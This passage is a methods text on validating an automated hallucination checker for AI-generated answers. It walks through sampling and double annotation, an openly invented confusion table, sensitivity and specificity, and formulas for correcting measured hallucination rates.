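The test answers should also be ones that a model produced naturally. HaluEval, another collection that Chen and colleagues used, contains incorrect answers that a model was told to write. Mistral 7B detected these with an F1 of 0.996 after training, compared with 0.66 to 0.67 on natural hallucinations. Deliberate errors apparently leave traces that a classifier can learn without comparing the answer with its source.

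### Validating a checker

A team can validate a checker in six steps:

1. Write down the rules on outside knowledge, reported speech and conflicting passages, and give the same rules to the annotators and the checker.
2. Draw claims at random from the system's own answers, with short and long contexts. Add extra claims that the checker labelled neutral or contradicted, because a random sample may have very few of these.
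3. Have two people label each claim without seeing the checker's label, and settle their disagreements.
4. Use one part of the sample to improve the prompt and keep the rest for the final measurement.
5. Compare the labels in a table with one row for each human label.
6. Repeat the measurement when the checker, the prompt, the answering model or the document collection changes.

The table below shows invented results for 400 claims.

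| Human label | Checker: entailed | Checker: neutral | Checker: contradicted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailed | 270 | 24 | 6 | 300 |
| Neutral | 18 | 50 | 12 | 80 |
| Contradicted | 2 | 5 | 13 | 20 |

The checker labels 333 of the 400 claims correctly, or 83%. It is correct on 90% of the entailed claims, 63% of the neutral ones and 65% of the contradicted ones. Only 13 of the 31 claims it labels as contradicted really are, so the team shouldn't report the checker's contradiction counts as they stand.

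If neutral and contradicted claims both count as hallucinations, the table can be summarised by sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of hallucinated claims that the checker flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of entailed claims that it leaves unflagged, here 270 of 300, or 90%.

### Correcting the measured rate

Suppose that the team now runs this checker on all its answers and the checker flags 20% of the claims. Some flags are false alarms, and some hallucinations have no flag. Let *p* be the true hallucination rate, *q* the measured rate, *s* the sensitivity and *t* the specificity. The flags come from two sources:

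$$q = p\,s + (1-p)(1-t)$$

Solving for *p* gives

$$p = \frac{q + t - 1}{s + t - 1}$$

Suppose a checker flags 20% of claims as hallucinations (*q* = 0.20), catches 80% of the real ones (*s* = 0.80) and correctly passes 90% of entailed claims (*t* = 0.90). The true hallucination rate is then 0.10 / 0.70, or about 14%. In 1,000 claims, that means about 143 hallucinations, of which the checker flags 114 and misses 29. It also flags 86 of the 857 entailed claims. The total of 200 flags matches the measured rate of 20%, but 43% of those flags are wrong.

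When hallucinations are rare, the corrected rate depends heavily on specificity, because most claims are entailed and even a small false-alarm rate produces many flags. A specificity of 90% measured on 300 claims has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 87% to 93%. Over that range, the corrected rate runs from about 10% to 18%, even if the sensitivity is exactly 80%. A team should report the interval along with the corrected rate. If the formula gives a negative rate, either the checker's false-alarm rate is lower on the new answers than it was in validation, or chance has distorted one of the measurements.

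The formula also assumes that the checker makes errors at the same rates on the new answers as on the validation sample. These rates can differ between answering models. In Valjakka and colleagues' published counts, GPT-5-mini with the correctness prompt had a sensitivity of 82% and a specificity of 94% on Gemma's answers, but a specificity of only 78% on Mistral's. It flagged 54% of Mistral's answers, while the annotator flagged 51%. Correcting the 54% with the error rates from Gemma's answers gives 63%, which is further from the annotator's rate than the uncorrected figure. Each answering model therefore needs its own validation sample.

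The same method works for three labels. Let *M*<sub>lk</sub> be the share of claims with human label *k* to which the checker gives label *l*. The measured share of label *l* is then

$$q_l = \sum_k M_{lk}\,p_k$$

and the team can solve the three equations for the true shares *p*<sub>k</sub>. With the checker in the table, true shares of 86% entailed, 12% neutral and 2% contradicted would appear as about 80%, 15% and 5%. The measured contradiction rate would be more than twice the real one.

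If people can label a fresh sample from the same run, a simpler method works without any assumptions about earlier error rates. The team draws one random sample from the flagged claims and another from the unflagged ones, has people label both, and weights each sample's hallucination rate by its group's share of all claims. In the example, people would confirm about 57% of the flags and find hallucinations in about 3.6% of the unflagged claims, so the estimate is 0.20 × 0.57 + 0.80 × 0.036, or 14% again. The unflagged sample has to be large, because 200 unflagged claims would contain only about seven hallucinations.
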